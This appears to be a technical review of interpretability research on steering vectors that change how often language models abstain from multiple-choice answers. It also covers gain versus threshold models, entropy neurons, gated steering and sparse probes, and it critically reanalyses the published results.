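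As right answers increased, wrong answers about doubled, from 16.6 to 33.1 per 100 questions. There were about 1.5 new right answers for each new wrong one. That would raise the score on an exam with no penalty for wrong answers, but it would leave a user worse off if one wrong answer harms them more than one and a half missing answers.

The steered non-expert answered 3.1 more questions per 100 than the unsteered expert but got only 0.2 more right. This makes the method's limit clearer, since steering the model to abstain less than the expert added almost nothing but errors.

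### Other prompts, tests and base models

The 60% figure depends heavily on the setting. Huang and colleagues applied the same vector to other prompt formats and to two other tests, ARC Challenge (school science questions) and CommonsenseQA, each with an added "I am not sure" option. The table shows the same calculation for the non-expert role at $\alpha$ = 4. Mistral has its own vector, added in layers 14 to 22.

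| Model and test | Abstention rate | Accuracy | Answers given before steering, right | New answers, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MMLU, main prompt | 44.8% → 3.7% | 38.7% → 63.2% | 70% | 60% |
| Llama, MMLU, bare instruction | 53.8% → 8.3% | 26.4% → 41.8% | 57% | 34% |
| Llama, MMLU, chat format | 18.0% → 0.3% | 54.9% → 60.7% | 67% | 33% |
| Llama, ARC | 43.9% → 0.5% | 47.2% → 80.5% | 84% | 77% |
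| Llama, CommonsenseQA | 15.0% → 0.3% | 62.9% → 72.7% | 74% | 67% |
| Mistral, ARC | 73.9% → 44.7% | 22.6% → 46.8% | 86% | 83% |
| Mistral, CommonsenseQA | 61.4% → 19.0% | 30.8% → 57.3% | 80% | 62% |

The method succeeded in reducing abstention in every row, including on tests and in wordings not used to build the vector. On ARC, the new answers were nearly as good as the old ones, but with the bare instruction or the chat format, only about a third were right, not far above guessing. In these formats, the non-expert was abstaining mostly on questions it could not answer, or steering turned some previously correct answers into wrong ones.

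A strength $\alpha$ that works well with one prompt can be too high for another. With the bare instruction, raising $\alpha$ from 3 to 4 made the non-expert answer 14.8 more questions per 100 but added only 3.3 right answers. That is 22% of the additional answers, no better than chance. In the chat format, the same increase lowered accuracy from 61.4% to 60.7%.

Huang and colleagues also tried graded roles, from a "level 0" to a "level 3" expert. Before steering, Llama's abstention rate on ARC fell from 29.5% at level 0 to 1.7% at level 3. They interpret this gradation as a sign that their coordinates act as a continuous control, but the prompts produced it. With the vector added, every level abstained on less than 0.2% of questions, which left almost no room for differences between levels. They also write that steering improved accuracy in all roles on CommonsenseQA, yet Llama's level 2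 and level 3 experts, which had almost no abstentions to convert into answers, lost 0.8 and 1.2 points.

On ARC, Mistral's accuracy for the level 1 expert rose by 15.3 points, while abstention fell by only 12.7. Even if every new answer was right, at least 2.6 questions per 100 must have changed from a wrong answer to a right one. Accuracy also rose by more than abstention fell at levels 2 and 3. The vector must therefore have changed which option the model preferred, as well as its willingness to answer.

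The last transfer is from instruction-tuned models to their base models, which were trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Llama's base model abstained on 61.2% of questions as a non-expert. A vector built from its own activations reduced this to 42.6%, and the instruction-tuned model's vector reduced it to 7.4%. In Mistral's base model, abstention fell from 94.9% to 84.4% with its own vector and to 23.6% with the instruction-tuned model's. In Qwen's, it fell from 18.3% to below 1% with either vector.

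Huang and colleagues conclude that the mechanism arises in pre-training and that instruction tuning merely sharpens it. The transfer shows that the base model's later layers respond to this direction in much the same way, which is plausible given how much of a base model usually survives tuning. The evidence for sharpening is weaker. If the roles separate the base model's activations less widely, its own vector will be shorter, and the same $\alpha$ will push the activations less. Comparing vectors of equal length would show whether the tuned model's direction is actually cleaner. By the calculation above, only about 50% of the Llama base model's new answers were right, and about 44% of Mistral's.

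### Does the vector encode the letter E?

In all these tests, "I am not sure" is option E. When the non-expert abstains and the expert does not, their activations at the last token may differ because one reflects more confidence, or because one leads to E and the other to A, B, C or D. Averaging over many questions does not remove the letter difference, because the expert's answers vary among four letters while the non-expert's answer is always E. Llama abstained on 44.8% of questions as a non-expert and 6.9% as an expert, so on at least 37.9% of questions it chose E only as a non-expert. Selecting pairs because the replies differ makes such cases an even larger share.

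A vector that only lowered the logit of E would reproduce much of what Huang and colleagues found. The model would choose the highest-scoring option among A to D, and the non-expert's score would approach 62.8%, as it did in their experiments. Reversing the vector would increase abstention. The effect would carry over to ARC, CommonsenseQA, other wordings and base models, because E is the abstention option in all of them.

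Research on multiple-choice answering makes this a realistic worry. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) patched activations between prompts and traced the choice of answer letter to between one and three middle layers at the last token, in models that included Llama 3.1 8B. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) found that models first select an option and attach its letter later, close to where they give the answer. The role vector also comes from the last token. Wong and colleagues could read the letter there reliably only in later layers, possibly after the layers that the role vector uses, which is some reassurance. But the earlier layers might still carry the option's position, and "I am not sure" is always the fifth option as well as always E.

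Other researchers guard against this when they build steering vectors. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, randomized which letter stood for the target behaviour so that the vector would not just encode "A" or "B". Even then, how well steering worked often depended on the letter. Shuffling the letters is therefore necessary but may not be sufficient.

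Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, took a stricter approach with Gemma 3 27B. They contrasted 25 high-confidence with 25 low-confidence answers, balanced the chosen options between the two groups, and tested the resulting vector on separate questions. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly, so the vector cannot be a simple contrast between choosing to abstain and choosing to answer. It could still carry some trace of the abstention option, because they defined confidence as the probability of the best real option minus that of abstaining. The abstention option had an average probability of 0.27 in the low-confidence group and 0.12 in the high-confidence group.

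The easiest check on the role vector would be to move "I am not sure" to a different position and see whether the old vector still reduces abstention. One could also build a new vector using only questions on which the two roles choose different answers from A to D.

### Tests without an abstention option

Some of the existing experiments are relevant to the question because they do not offer "I am not sure" as an answer. The table shows the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, when Huang and colleagues added the vector at $\alpha$ = 4 without a role prompt. The first five tests emphasize knowledge and reasoning, and the last three measure factual accuracy.

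| Test | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −1.0 | +0.7 | −1.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | +1.7 | +2.6 | −3.4 |
| GPQA | +0.9 | +2.2 | +0.3 |
| AR-LSAT | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| LogiQA | +0.8 | +0.7 | −0.2 |
| TruthfulQA, first version | −5.0 | −1.4 | −0.4 |
| TruthfulQA, second version | −3.3 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| FACTOR | −3.3 | +1.2 | −5.0 |

MMLU-Pro is the most useful test of the letter hypothesis. Its questions have up to ten options, so E is often an ordinary answer and sometimes the right one. A vector that suppressed E as much as it reduced abstention on MMLU would make a model miss most of the questions where E is right. If about a tenth of right answers are E, Llama would lose up to 3.6 of its 36.1 points, minus any it gained on questions where it had wrongly chosen E. Instead it gained 1.7 points, and Qwen gained 2.6. Mistral lost 3.4, which is close to the loss expected under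 the letter hypothesis, though other causes could produce the same loss. Sorting the MMLU-Pro answers by letter would show how often each model still chose E.

Steering with the vector also raised a rating that involves no letters. Huang and colleagues asked models to rate their "reasoning willingness" on MMLU-Pro questions from 0 to 9. Steering increased the average rating from about 4.9 to 7.6 and reduced the standard deviation from 1.91 to 0.55. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, it raised the probability of the chosen answer in all three models, whether the prompt called the model an expert, a non-expert, confident or unconfident. A vector for the letter E alone would be unlikely to have all these effects. The vector probably represents something more general about confidence or assertiveness, mixed with the letter to an unknown degree. No one has yet measured how much each contributes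 to the 41-point fall in abstention.

The accuracy results are weaker than Huang and colleagues claim. They write that steering "consistently amplifies reasoning performance" and give as the example a 12.1% gain on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In their own table, Llama rises from 31.9% to 32.8% and Qwen from 33.4% to 35.6%. Those are gains of 0.9 and 2.2 percentage points, or 2.8% and 6.6% in relative terms, and neither measure gives 12.1%. They merged two GPQA subsets of 448 and 198 questions, so Llama's gain is about six questions.

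Huang and colleagues also describe a trade-off in which positive steering helps reasoning but harms factual accuracy, while negative steering acts as a "caution filter". Llama's results fit this description, but Qwen's do not. Qwen improved on two of the three factual measures with positive steering, and negative steering lowered its score on all eight tests, by as much as 6.4 points on FACTOR. In Mistral, positive steering made the distribution over answers much more concentrated without improving the answers, which they call "unwarranted certainty". They rightly regard this as a safety risk, because a vector that makes a hesitant model useful can also make a model sound certain when it lacks the relevant information.

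These tests are also evidence against the idea that the vector controls only willingness to answer. When a model cannot abstain, making it more willing to answer should not change which options it chooses. Changes of up to five points mean that at least one answer in twenty went from right to wrong on some tests. The paper's title calls the mechanism gain control, while its text describes "globally lowering the decision threshold". These are different operations, and neither should reorder the options in this way.

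Finally, Huang and colleagues looked for the effect in free text. They gave Llama and Qwen 300 school-level maths problems from GSM8K, added the vector only at the last token of the prompt, and let the models write out their solutions. They counted assertive phrases such as "therefore" and "the answer is", hedges such as "maybe" and "I think", and self-corrections such as "wait". Their confidence ratio is the number of assertive phrases divided by one plus the number of hedges and self-corrections. As $\alpha$ increased from −4 to 0 to +4, the ratio rose from 0.91 to 1.08 to 1.37 in Llama and from 0.27 to 0.31 to 0.33 in Qwen.

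The counts behind the ratios are less consistent than the ratios themselves. In Qwen, hedges fell from 722 to 539 and self-corrections from 1,245 to 1,042, as expected if steering made the model more confident. In Llama, hedges rose from 7 to 22, although the caption to the results links hedging to negative steering. Llama's ratio still rose because assertive phrases increased from 279 to 427. With so few hedges to divide by, its ratio is close to the number of assertive phrases per solution, and these phrases include "just", "simply" and "hence", which are common in any worked solution. If steering made Llama's solutions longer, both counts would rise without any change in confidence. Dividing the counts by the length of the text would test this. Qwen's results are better evidence that the vector affects more than the choice of an answer letter, although they concern how the model words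 its reasoning and not whether it withholds an answer.

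## Gain and threshold shift

Huang and colleagues describe their vector both as gain control and as a lower decision threshold, but these descriptions make different predictions about which questions a model will start to answer.

Suppose a model has evidence of strength $e$ for its best answer, and gives that answer with probability

$$P(\text{answer}) = \sigma(ge - b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-x)}.$$

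Here $g$ is the gain and $b$ is the amount the weighted evidence has to exceed. The model is equally likely to answer and to abstain when $e = b/g$. Changing $b$ moves the curve sideways without altering its steepness, which is a threshold shift. Changing $g$ makes the curve steeper or flatter.

The table starts from $g = 1$ and $b = 2$ and gives the probability of answering at five levels of evidence.

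| | $e = 0$ | $e = 1$ | $e = 2$ | $e = 3$ | $e = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ($g = 1$, $b = 2$) | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Threshold shift ($g = 1$, $b = 1$) | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| Gain on the evidence ($g = 2$, $b = 2$) | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% | >99% |
| Gain on the whole sum ($g = 2$, $b = 4$) | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |

Halving $b$ and doubling $g$ both move the halfway point from 2 to 1. Both also raise answering from 27% to 50% on questions with $e = 1$, so an experimenter who tested only those questions could not tell the two changes apart. When the model has no evidence, halving $b$ (the threshold shift) more than doubles the guessing rate, while doubling $g$ (the gain on the evidence) leaves it at 12%. The gain is therefore better for a developer who wants fewer needless abstentions without more made-up answers.

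In the last row, the gain multiplies everything inside the sigmoid, including $b$. The halfway point stays at 2, so the model answers more of the well-supported questions and fewer of the poorly supported ones. Whether a gain makes a model more likely to answer therefore depends on where in the computation it is applied.

### The borrowed term

In neuroscience, gain usually means the slope of the relation between a neuron's input and its firing rate. If a neuron fires 10, 20 and 30 times a second at three levels of brightness, doubling its gain gives 20, 40 and 60, which also doubles the differences between the levels. Adding a constant 10 instead gives 20, 30 and 40, which raises activity but leaves the differences unchanged. Attention and chemicals such as dopamine can change the gain of many neurons at once, which makes gain attractive to anyone looking for a single control over decisiveness.

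Huang and colleagues call their coordinates "digital dopamine", which they intend as a metaphor for gain modulation. They cite a 2025 study by Kocharian, Redish and Rothwell on how dopamine regulates confidence and changes of mind. In their account, dopamine supplies the motivation to overcome inhibition and commit to a choice, and increasing $\alpha$ likewise pushes a model's internal state past the threshold for acting. Pushing a state past a threshold is an addition, however, so the analogy conveys the idea of a control separate from knowledge without establishing whether that control changes the slope.

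### Multiplying the logits cannot change a greedy choice

A gain that multiplies all the logits by the same positive number $c$ cannot change a greedy model's reply. Suppose option $i$ has the highest logit, so that $z_i > z_j$ for every other option $j$. Then $cz_i > cz_j$ for every $j$, so option $i$ still has the highest logit and greedy decoding still selects it. The same holds at every later token.

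Take a question on which the logits for A to E are 2.0, 1.0, 0.5, 0.0 and 2.4, where E is "I am not sure":

| | A | B | C | D | E | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31% | 11% | 7% | 4% | 46% | E |
| All logits doubled | 29% | 4% | 1% | 1% | 65% | E |
| All logits halved | 27% | 17% | 13% | 10% | 33% | E |
| Only E lowered, by 1 | 44% | 16% | 10% | 6% | 24% | A |

Doubling all the logits raises the probability of abstaining from 46% to 65%, because it increases the probability of whichever option is already most likely. Lowering only the logit of E, the abstain option, by 1 instead makes A the most likely option, at 44%.

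The proof does not cover sampling. A model that picks tokens at random according to their probabilities would abstain on 65% of such questions after doubling and on 33% after halving. The argument therefore can't rule out a gain on the final logits in studies where the model samples its replies.

### What the role vector changes

In the edit $h \to h + \alpha r$, $\alpha$ sets how much of the fixed role vector $r$ is added to the model's own activation $h$, whereas a gain would multiply $h$ itself. Performance peaks near $\alpha = 4$, with too little effect below 2 and over-steering above 6. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign of gain control, but many steering vectors would give such a curve, since a small $\alpha$ does little and a large one pushes activations out of their normal range.

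The abstention results come from greedy choices, so the proof applies to them. In Llama's non-expert role, steering removed 41 abstentions per 100 questions. Multiplying the final logits by a positive number could not have removed any of them. On each of those questions, "I am not sure" scored higher than every answer before steering and lower than at least one afterwards, so the vector must have shifted E relative to the answers.

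If the vector only lowered E's logit, a right answer could never become a wrong one. Huang and colleagues found that 1.8% of questions went from right to wrong, which is about one in twenty of those the non-expert had answered correctly. The vector therefore behaves much like a pure shift in E's logit, but it also reorders some of the answers.

When E is absent, the results look more like sharpening, since the chosen answer became more probable while accuracy on ordinary MMLU hardly moved. Multiplying the logits would raise that probability without changing accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, Mistral's entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the answers, fell. Huang and colleagues conclude from this that their neurons work purely as a gain control, sharpening the distribution "to force a decision". But a greedy model always picks the most probable answer, so sharpening cannot force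 it to decide. Mistral's accuracy on MMLU-Pro also fell, so some of its answers must have changed, which sharpening alone would not cause.

Steady accuracy is a weak test of sharpening because gains and losses can cancel. A stricter test is to plot the log ratios of the option probabilities with and without steering and check whether one multiplier fits them all. The logarithm of $p_A/p_B$ equals $z_A - z_B$, so multiplying the logits by $c$ multiplies every log ratio by $c$. In the example above, doubling the logits raises the difference between A and B from 1.0 to 2.0 and the difference between B and C from 0.5 to 1.0. A vector that only boosted the leading option would leave the difference between B and C unchanged.

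A single cause could still produce both the shift against E and the sharpening. Suppose the logits of A to D are the evidence for each answer multiplied by a gain, while E's logit stays fixed. With a gain of 1, the logits are 2.0, 1.0, 0.5, 0.0 and 2.4, and the model abstains. With a gain of 2, they become 4.0, 2.0, 1.0, 0.0 and 2.4. A's probability is then 71%, the highest of the five, and the distribution over the four answers is sharper. This gain scales the evidence before the model compares it with E, as in the third row of the first table.

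Adding a fixed vector could produce such a gain because later layers multiply signals together. In Llama's feed-forward blocks, for example, one set of values acts as a gate that multiplies another. If a gate normally has the value 1, adding 1 to it doubles whatever passes through. Huang and colleagues cite work by Mante and colleagues (2013) on the monkey brain, in which context signals change how a population of neurons processes its input without changing the connections between them. A gate in the later layers would be a reasonable counterpart, but the experiments so far do not show that the role vector acts on one.

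### Comparing slope with position

Taking the log-odds of answering turns the sigmoid into a straight line:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{answer})}{1 - P(\text{answer})} = ge - b.$$

An experiment could test directly whether the vector shifts the threshold or changes the gain on the evidence. Researchers would first ask every question without an abstention option and without steering, and record the model's confidence in its best answer as the measure of evidence. They would then offer "I am not sure" as an option, apply several doses of the vector, and plot the log-odds of answering against the recorded confidence, with one line per dose. The lines would be parallel if the vector shifts the threshold, but would have different slopes and meet at zero evidence if it changes the gain.

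The measure of evidence must come from a separate run without steering, because the vector also raises the probability of the chosen answer. Measuring confidence during steering would shift part of the effect from the vertical axis to the horizontal one. Moderate doses are better than strong ones for estimating a slope, because at $\alpha = 4$ the non-expert abstains on fewer than 4% of questions.

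Kumaran and colleagues ran the unsteered half of this experiment. They measured GPT-4o's confidence on 1,000 four-option questions, rescaled it to match the model's actual accuracy, then asked the same questions again with an option to abstain. At about 77% confidence, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain. Near that point, a 10-point increase in confidence lowered the probability of abstaining by about 12 points. With confidence measured from 0 to 1, this corresponds to a $g$ of about 4.9 and a $b$ of about 3.75. The transition is gradual, and the formula predicts that the model would abstain about a quarter of the time even at full confidence. The prompt probably contributed to this caution, since it included warnings that some questions might have no correct option (all of them had one) and that it was better to be safe than sorry.

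In a further experiment, they told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated level, and varied that level from 0% to 100%. The instruction was meant to move the threshold, and abstention did rise with the stated level. GPT-4o followed the instruction loosely. When its confidence was 80%, it already abstained half the time at a stated level of only about 46%. The fitted formula adds separate terms for confidence and the stated level, so it assumes that the slope for confidence is the same at every stated level. Adding a term for the product of the two would show whether the instruction also changes the slope.

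Their steering experiment has the same gap. They attribute about a quarter of the effect on abstention to a "policy shift", meaning a change in how confidence translates into abstaining. That quantity combines a change in the intercept with a change in the slope, and the two need to be separated here.

The rates that Huang and colleagues published allow a crude version of the comparison, using the role in the prompt as a stand-in for evidence. Under the sigmoid model, a threshold shift multiplies the odds of abstaining by the same factor in every role, and Llama's results roughly fit this prediction. At $\alpha = -3$, its abstention rate on MMLU rose from 44.8% to 65.1% as a non-expert and from 6.9% to 14.6% as an expert. These are increases of 20 and 8 percentage points, but the odds rose by a factor of 2.3 in both roles. At $\alpha = 4$, the odds fell by a factor of 21 for the non-expert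 and 28 for the expert, which is also fairly close given how rarely the steered expert abstained.

Mistral behaves differently. On ARC, the same calculation gives a fall by a factor of 1.4 when the prompt called the model "an honest person" and by a factor of 10 when it called the model a level 3 expert. Steering increased the difference between roles, as a change in gain might. Neither result settles whether steering changes the gain or shifts the threshold, because a role is not evidence about a particular question, and averaging over thousands of questions can distort the slope. But the results suggest that one label may not fit all the models.

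### Entropy neurons

A transformer's final normalization can produce a true gain on the logits. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final residual vector by a measure of its overall size. (The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, a step Llama's version omits.) Anything that makes the vector larger without directly affecting the logits therefore shrinks everything else in it.

Suppose the final vector is (3, 4, 0) and the logits depend only on its first two entries. Its length is 5, so dividing by the length gives (0.6, 0.8, 0). If a neuron adds 12 to the third entry, the vector becomes (3, 4, 12), with length 13. Dividing by 13 gives about (0.23, 0.31, 0.92). The first two entries have shrunk to 5/13, or 38%, of their former values, and every logit shrinks by the same factor. In the five-option example, E's probability would fall from 46% to 30%, but E would still be the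 most likely option.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) showed that real models do something similar. Earlier researchers had noticed MLP neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 with unusually large output weights but almost no direct effect on the logits. This was puzzling because training penalizes large weights, which tends to remove those that serve no purpose. Gurnee and colleagues named these neurons entropy neurons, after their effect on the spread of the output distribution.

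This happens because the matrix that converts the final vector into logits is almost insensitive to some directions. In GPT-2 Small, the matrix maps 768 dimensions to 50,257 tokens, and about a dozen directions have almost no effect on any logit. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively to these directions. To test whether neurons act through normalization, Stolfo and colleagues set them to their average activation, once letting the normalization respond and once holding its divisor fixed. Fixing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 random neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed much of the effect on the model's predictions, and in some cases most of it.

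They found such neurons in models of up to 7 billion parameters, including LLaMA2 7B. Normalization accounted for about 80% of the neurons' effect in GPT-2, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma. "Gain" therefore describes the effect well in the first three but only partly in the other two.

Entropy neurons appear to hedge against confident errors. GPT-2 Small becomes very confident about the next token when a passage repeats itself. Stolfo and colleagues kept one entropy neuron's activation from rising above its earlier average during the repetition, and the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%. In ordinary text, the neuron made correct predictions slightly worse but limited the penalty when the model was confidently wrong.

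By the proof above, an entropy neuron that worked only through normalization could not make a greedy model abstain. It could still change how often a model abstains when sampling, or how confident an answer looks to someone reading its probabilities. Stolfo and colleagues studied next-token prediction and left question answering to future work, so their results show that a gain on the logits exists but do not connect it to abstention.

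### Token frequency neurons

The same paper introduced token frequency neurons, which change confidence differently. They raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in the training text. Moving the output towards these overall frequencies usually makes a model less confident, since they are a sensible guess when the model has no better information. One such neuron in Pythia 410M moves the output this way by suppressing common tokens, because the model otherwise predicts them more often than their frequency warrants.

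Because the change differs from token to token, it can alter a greedy choice. Suppose the token for A is 20 times as common in training text as the token for E. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so a neuron that added 0.2 times the log frequency would raise A by 0.6 relative to E. In the five-option example, E leads by 0.4, so the model would switch from abstaining to answering A because "A" is a common token, regardless of the evidence for that option. This is another reason to vary the letter of the abstention option.

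### Later work on entropy neurons

If entropy neurons act through normalization, removing the normalization should disable them. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed it from all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced each variable divisor with a constant, one layer at a time, and trained the model briefly after each replacement to let it adapt. The entropy neurons were inactive in the resulting models, which strongly supports the proposed mechanism. The models still predicted text almost as well as before. The largest one became highly overconfident on a very small number of sequences, but overall GPT-2 seems able to do without this form of gain control.

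Entropy neurons also do not seem to explain why a chat model's confidence differs from its base model's. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) identified ten of them in the last layer of each model and found that base and post-trained versions had mostly the same ones, with very similar weights. The comparison covers only the weights, so post-training could still change how strongly earlier layers activate these neurons.

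Such a change is plausible because Stolfo and colleagues found that attention heads that detect repeated text drive the activity of one entropy neuron. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) follows up on this link by investigating whether entropy neurons help regulate copying from the prompt when the prompt conflicts with what the model learned in training.

### Steering that depends on the question

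The role vector is applied at the same strength for every question. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) developed a method that adjusts the strength according to signs of doubt in the model's activations. Their main model, LLaVA 1.6 Mistral 7B, answers questions about images. To find these signs, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. They selected three features that were more active when the model correctly chose "Unanswerable" and three that were more active when it answered correctly. The letter of the "Unanswerable" option varied at random, so these features are unlikely to represent a particular letter.

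The steering vector $v$ adds the directions of the abstention features and subtracts those of the answering features. A gate $G$ between 0 and 1 sets how much of it each question $x$ receives:

$$h \to h + \alpha\, G(x)\, v, \qquad G(x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{u(x) - \tau}{T}\right).$$

Here $u(x)$ is the average activation of the abstention features at the last token of the prompt. Hasanov and colleagues set $\tau$ midway between the average values of $u(x)$ on unanswerable and answerable training examples, and $T$ to a quarter of the distance between those averages. A typical unanswerable question therefore gets $\sigma(2)$, or 88%, of the full dose, and a typical answerable one gets 12%.

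The strongest abstention feature in layer 24 had an average activation of 19.9 on unanswerable examples and 4.5 on answerable ones. If the gate used this feature alone, $\tau$ would be 12.2 and $T$ about 3.8. With $\alpha = 5$, the value used on one of the paper's benchmarks, an activation of 19.9 would produce a dose of 4.4, an activation of 16 would produce 3.6, and an activation of 4.5 would produce 0.6.

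Gated steering acts partly as a gain. Near the midpoint, each extra unit of the reading increases the dose by $\alpha/(4T)$, or about 0.33. If each unit of dose raises the feature's activation by about one unit, the method enlarges differences between questions there by about a third. It adds almost nothing far below the midpoint and a nearly constant amount far above it. The experimenters built this dependence into the method, so it isn't evidence that an unmodified model has such a gate.

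Hasanov and colleagues also tested a pure threshold shift, which adds a constant to the logit of the abstention option. Comparing the two methods shows how much the more elaborate one gains. The table below gives LLaVA's results on UNK-VQA, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions about images. The last column is the harmonic mean of the other two, which is low if either is low.

| | Answerable, right | Unanswerable, abstained | Harmonic mean |
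|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 37.5% | 33.2% | 35.2 |
| Abstention logit + 1 | 31.2% | 43.3% | 36.3 |
| Abstention logit + 2 | 29.4% | 53.8% | 38.0 |
| Gated steering | 31.5% | 50.3% | 38.7 |

In the paper's main comparison, gated steering leads a threshold shift with a constant of 1 by 2.4 points. With a constant of 2, the lead is only 0.7 points. Interpolating between the two constants suggests that a threshold shift that abstained on 50.3% of the unanswerable questions would get about 30.0% of the answerable ones right, compared with 31.5% under gated steering. The gate and the features seem to make the method slightly more selective than a plain shift, but adding a constant to one logit achieves most of the improvement in abstention on this benchmark.

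The comparison on a second benchmark is poor evidence for the gate, although the advantage looks much larger there. On unanswerable questions, which do not fit the image, the model abstained 84.6% of the time with gated steering and 59.3% with the threshold shift. But the unmodified model abstained 78.1% of the time, and the threshold shift only raises the logit of the abstention option, which cannot make a greedy model abstain less. The runs must therefore have differed in some other way, perhaps in how the replies were scored.

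## Neurons that predict a behaviour and neurons that control it

Most of the steering vectors discussed so far come from average differences between two sets of activations. Another common method is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a behaviour from a model's activations, and then keep the units the probe relies on. Researchers have used this method to find "neurons" for ambiguity and for made-up answers, and have then altered them to see whether the behaviour changed. The neurons have mostly predicted the behaviour well, but the evidence that they control it is much more mixed.

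### How a sparse probe selects units

A typical probe is a logistic regression. It gives each unit $j$ a weight $\theta_j$ and predicts the behaviour with probability $\sigma(\sum_j \theta_j x_j + b)$, where $x_j$ is the unit's activation. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, call a probe $k$-sparse if at most $k$ of its weights are nonzero. Testing every set of $k$ units quickly becomes impractical as $k$ grows, since there are about 11 billion ways to choose three of the 4,096 coordinates in Llama 3 8B's residual stream. So researchers use shortcuts, such as ranking units by their difference in means or by their weights in a probe trained on all the units.

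A third shortcut, the L1 penalty, selects units during training. The probe minimizes

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|.$$

Moving a weight away from zero adds a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit, so the weight stays at exactly zero unless moving it reduces the error by more than $\lambda$ per unit. A large $\lambda$ leaves only a few neurons with nonzero weights.

When two units carry the same information, the penalty tends to keep only one. Suppose unit 2's activation is always 0.9 times that of unit 1. The probe's prediction then depends only on $\theta_1 + 0.9\,\theta_2$. If this sum needs to be 1.8, three ways to reach it are:

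| | $\theta_1$ | $\theta_2$ | L1 penalty, $\lvert\theta_1\rvert + \lvert\theta_2\rvert$ | L2 penalty, $\theta_1^2 + \theta_2^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 only | 1.80 | 0 | **1.80** | 3.24 |
| Unit 2 only | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Both units | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.89 | **1.79** |

All three probes make identical predictions. The L1 penalty is lowest for unit 1 alone, so a probe fitted with that penalty drops unit 2, although unit 2 predicts the behaviour equally well. The L2 penalty, which adds up squared weights, favours keeping both. With real data, a little noise can determine which of two similar units an L1 fit keeps.

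Suppose that the later layers that determine whether the model answers depend on unit 2 but not on unit 1. The probe has selected unit 1, which predicts the behaviour perfectly, but zeroing it would not change whether the model answers. Conversely, the constant neuron from the earlier discussion of resampling affects abstention, but a probe can't use it to predict abstention.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021) found this gap between prediction and use in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*. They ranked the 768 coordinates of a multilingual model's word representations by how much each revealed about grammatical attributes such as number or gender. Two rankings came from probes and a third from differences in means. The third did not excel at prediction, but when they altered the top-ranked coordinates, it was better at finding ones the model used. They also found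 that a good classifier given randomly chosen coordinates sometimes beat a weaker classifier given its own top-ranked coordinates, so a probe's accuracy does not reliably measure how well it selects coordinates.

The units a probe finds also depend on its examples. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians' names. If the other examples are random words, the probe may find units that respond to any person. If they are all names of other people, it may find units that respond to politics in general. Gurnee and colleagues also caution that residual coordinates are less likely than MLP neurons to have individual meanings, because nothing in the design of the residual stream favours one set of axes over another.

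### Ambiguity-encoding neurons

Zhang and colleagues' study of ambiguity relies on a probe of this kind. They took ambiguous questions from two datasets, AmbigQA and SituatedQA, and paired each with a clearer version. For example, they clarified "Who was the president in 1989?" by adding "in Russia". They averaged the residual stream in layer 14 over all the tokens of each question, trained a probe on 400 questions of each kind, and ranked the coordinates by the size of their weights. Their "ambiguity-encoding neurons" are therefore coordinates of the residual stream.

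To decide how many coordinates to keep, they added random noise to the top ones and looked for a sharp fall in the probe's accuracy. This left one coordinate in Mistral 7B, one in Gemma 7B and three in Llama 3.1 8B. For each model, both datasets gave the same coordinates. The noise test shows which coordinates the probe relies on, but it doesn't show whether the model relies on them too. A better test was to train new probes on the selected coordinates alone. These were 88.6% to 96.9% accurate, compared with 90.7% to 97.1% for probes that could use every coordinate. Existing methods based on prompting or on the entropy of the output were 47% to 62% accurate.

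It is less certain that the coordinates encode ambiguity. The clear questions are the ambiguous ones with words added, so they are usually longer, and averaging over tokens can turn length into a strong signal. Many language models have a few residual coordinates with enormous values on the first token and ordinary values elsewhere. If such a coordinate is 300 on the first token and near 0 on the others, its average is 30 for a question of 10 tokens and 20 for one of 15. A probe could separate the two sets very well using this coordinate alone. Length would also explain why the same coordinates came first on both datasets. To check for false alarms, Zhang and colleagues tested the small probes on TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, and the probes classified 89% to 99% of its questions as clear. But trivia questions tend to be long, so a probe that detected only length would also classify most of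 them as clear. Comparing ambiguous and clear questions of equal length would show whether the probes detect ambiguity or only length.

Zhang and colleagues compared ambiguous questions on which the model had abstained with clear questions it had answered, and used PCA to obtain a steering vector. They then added either the whole vector or only its entries for certain coordinates. The table shows how often the steered models abstained on 500 ambiguous questions from each dataset.

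| Model and dataset | No steering | Selected coordinates | Top 100 coordinates | Full vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (1 selected), AmbigQA | 0% | 18.0% | 38.4% | 68.8% |
| Mistral 7B (1 selected), SituatedQA | 0% | 23.8% | 35.4% | 73.6% |
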